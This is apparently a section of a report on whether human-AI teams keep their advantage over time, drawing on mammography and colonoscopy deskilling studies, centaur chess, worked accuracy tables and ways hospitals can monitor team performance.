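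Better AI won't necessarily reduce these shared misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

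Giving a more sensitive test to women with clear results can find missed cancers sooner. The randomised trial *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* invited women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and offered half of the participants an MRI scan. This design can reveal cancers that the AI suspected and the radiologists missed, but not cancers that both missed, because women whom both had cleared were not eligible.

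*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two Nigerian clinics, comes closer to a full check. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The physician could therefore notice an illness that neither the health worker nor the model had suspected, and laboratory tests for common conditions gave a further check. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, the expert panel's review of AI advice covered only red alerts, so it couldn't find cases where the clinician made a mistake and the model gave no warning.

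## Observations of whether the benefit lasts

Most studies so far have measured a team once, with one version of an AI system and people who had used it for months at most. After that, people who use the system every day may stop practising the part of the job it does for them, while its developers release more accurate versions. Either change alters which errors the person and the system can correct for each other, so a gain measured at the start may not last.

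### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After installation, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

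| | Before installation, no AI | After installation, no AI | After installation, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after the software was installed. In this later period, the AI seems to add 2.9 points, but detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than the same endoscopists achieved before installation, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, if daily use of the software caused the fall, randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may overstate the benefit because the endoscopists in them do worse than usual when the AI is off.

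The last column could also reflect a change in the patients, since both of the later rates would be low if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The patients did change, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In a comment to Science Media Centre UK, which Science Media Centre Spain (2025) also published, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also didn't know how long the endoscopists had spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can check whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

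The fall was also larger among the five female endoscopists, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the fourteen men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's change was small enough to be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones closest to cancer) found per examination stayed the same.

Two other studies found no loss. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations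 in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. That is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as in Poland, where the adjusted odds fell by 31%, although the two studies measured different outcomes. The experienced Norwegians also did no better while they had the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

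Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, point to a difference in timing. The Polish study measured unaided work while the AI was still in use on other days, and the Norwegian study measured it after AI use had ended. The decline in Poland may therefore have been a lapse of attention that ends when people stop using the AI. Such a lapse would still matter for a team, because a person has to catch the AI's misses while the AI is in use. The Japanese study measured that period and found no decline, but three years of ordinary learning could have hidden one.

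I'd put it no more strongly than the Polish researchers do.

The researchers behind the colonoscopy study describe it as a way of generating hypotheses in their reply to letters about it, printed with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise calls the study an early signal.

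### Which cases people stop catching

A detection rate measures how many growths endoscopists find, but complementarity depends on which ones they find. In the earlier table of 1,000 cases, the human was right on 800, including 80 that the AI got wrong. Suppose the human's accuracy then slips to 78% because they now get 20 of those 800 wrong. If the AI gets all 20 right, opportunity stays at 8% and the oracle ceiling at 93%, but if it gets all 20 wrong, they fall to 6% and 91%. A hospital that tracked only the human's accuracy couldn't tell which had happened.

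The second kind of loss is a form of convergence, in which the human's errors come to overlap more with the AI's. This could plausibly happen in colonoscopy. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that people start looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, and so risk missing whatever the AI misses. They are particularly worried about sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, so it can't show whether endoscopists became worse at finding them.

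Few studies have measured whether human and AI errors converge over time. None of the three colonoscopy studies recorded which growths the AI would have found in the examinations done without it, so they can't be used to compare error correlations at two dates. The Norwegian trial offers a weak test of whether people learn an AI system's way of looking. Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, and the researchers expected the gain to persist, but after adjustment it did not. The fall in red alerts at the Kenyan clinics, however, hints at convergence, because it means that clinicians' first drafts came to agree with the AI more often, perhaps including cases where it was wrong.

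An AI can also converge toward the people it assists if developers train it on their decisions. Maia, a chess program trained only on human games so that it plays like a person, is an extreme example. Such a system would add little except consistency when paired with the people it imitates.

### Chess teams and stronger engines

Chess also has the longest record of how these teams perform as the AI keeps improving. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments open to any human, program, or team of both, known as a centaur. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, even though the best programs could already beat any human.

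The most famous winner was ZackS, a team of two amateurs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that they used three ordinary computers and four chess programs, or engines, against opponents who included computer-assisted grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) supports part of this. It compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments and found that skill at working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess.

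These victories are weaker evidence of complementarity than they seem, because a team that runs four engines has an advantage over a single engine even without human judgement. The evidence from move quality is also less clear-cut than the tournament results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer-chess researcher Kenneth Regan used a later engine to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching the later engine's moves, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for making the smallest errors.

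The human contribution then shrank. In a mailing-list post, *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, Chow (2010) predicted that future improvements would come mainly from the machines. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes the human's old job as choosing which engine to follow when engines disagreed. For years, engines were too strong for this to be worthwhile. Differences between newer engines have made the choice matter again, but a program now makes it. These are observers' accounts rather than measurements, and recent measurements are few. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 recent lines of chess research and found human-AI collaboration among the less explored topics.

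Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation helps explain the decline. They paired Maia, standing in for a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing itself. When the two preferred different moves, a "manager" chose between them. Each arrangement played 1,000 games against a third engine, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

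| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 0.50 at best |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's own results | 0.54 |
| Team, with an approximate oracle as manager | 0.80 |

At its strongest setting, the engine that served as manager would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves. But it managed the team less well than the trained network, which had learned the members' strengths and weaknesses but never saw the two suggested moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because the engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela would.

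They then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions and kept Maia the same. Both managers still beat Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still gained considerably by choosing Maia's move in a few positions where it mattered a great deal, so there was a benefit that the managers missed. But the oracle could foresee the opponent's replies, so no real manager could have captured the whole gain.

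### When the AI's error rate falls

The same thing can happen on yes-or-no questions even if the person doesn't change. Suppose the AI improves, while the human in the 1,000-case example stays 80% accurate and, working alone, would still catch 53% of the AI's errors. The human also overrules the AI at the same rates as in the team that scored 88%, rightly in 62.5% of the cases that only the human has right and wrongly in 15.4% of the cases that only the AI has right.

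| AI's errors | Only the human is right | Only the AI is right | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80 | 130 | 50 | 20 | 850 | 880 |
| 90 | 48 | 158 | 30 | 24 | 910 | 916 |
| 60 | 32 | 172 | 20 | 26 | 940 | 934 |
| 30 | 16 | 186 | 10 | 29 | 970 | 951 |

The team keeps improving, but it does worse than the AI alone once the AI's error rate drops below about 7.6%. Each wrong override still adds one error, which is a 0.7% increase on 150 errors but a 3.3% increase on 30. To match the AI in the last row, the person would have to cut wrong overrides from 29 to 10 while still making all the correct overrides.

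In mammography, an update to the AI used in the MASAI trial halved the number of radiologist-detected cancers that did not receive the AI's highest score. Radiologists had the most to add on these cancers, so the update left them fewer opportunities to add to the AI's results.

An AI system that is much more accurate than a person on average can still need a partner who has information it lacks. Suppose that 12 of the 30 errors in the last row fall among 20 cases in which the person has a decisive fact, like Meehl's broken leg, that is missing from the AI's data. If the person decides those 20 cases, gets 19 right, and leaves the rest to the AI, the team scores 981 and beats the AI by 11. A model that made better use of the same data might never remove those errors. Researchers can't test this in chess, where the player and the engine both see the whole board, but they can in medicine. The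 chest X-ray experiment found that patients' clinical histories made radiologists more accurate, and its AI had no access to them. That advantage lasts only until someone gives the AI the histories too.

### Changes that individuals can't see

A team's equipment, patients and software change over time, and its members may not notice the effect on their results. At the Polish centres, the AI arrived within weeks of the suspension of screening. Detection without AI fell by about a fifth, whichever change was responsible. The researchers found this in records they collected after the period had ended, which don't show whether any endoscopist had noticed.

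An individual endoscopist could hardly have been expected to notice the fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. Someone who performed 40 unaided examinations in each period would have found adenomas in about 11 patients before and 9 after, and chance alone typically moves such a count by nearly three. A centre would need about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Monitoring therefore has to pool results across people, and someone has to decide in advance to do it.

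Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. These periods keep people in practice and show how well they do unaided. They don't show whether the human and the AI still make different errors, because comparing their errors requires both to answer the same cases.

A hospital can get that information by recording the AI's answers on a random sample of cases and having people read the same cases without seeing those answers. Comparing both sets of answers with the true ones fills in all four cells of the table. The hospital needs true answers for some of the cases on which the person and the AI agree, because otherwise it can't detect the errors they share. The sample also has to be large, since detecting a fall in opportunity from 8% to 6% takes about 2,550 cases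 in each period.

The hospital can test with fewer cases when the answers are already known, because it can choose ones that the AI gets wrong and mix them into ordinary work. In the colorectal endoscopy data described earlier, advice reduced the share of AI errors that clinicians caught from 52% to 42%. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 390 AI errors in each round of testing. Collecting that many from ordinary work would take about 2,600 cases if the AI were wrong 15% of the time, and 13,000 if it were wrong 3% of the time. The hospital needs to replace the chosen cases after a software update, because the new version may get them right and fail on others.

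The easiest check is to track how often overrides turn out to be right, provided that people record their own answer before they see the AI's. When the AI is the stronger member, overrides do harm if fewer than half of them are right. This share is hard to judge from a small number of overrides. With the 54 in the table's second row, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. A falling share is also ambiguous. In the table it drops from 71% to 26% although the person's skill never changes, but a person who was losing skill beside an unchanged AI could produce the same trend. Blind readings can distinguish these cases. A person whose skill is steady should overrule the AI less often, while one who is losing skill needs practice without it.
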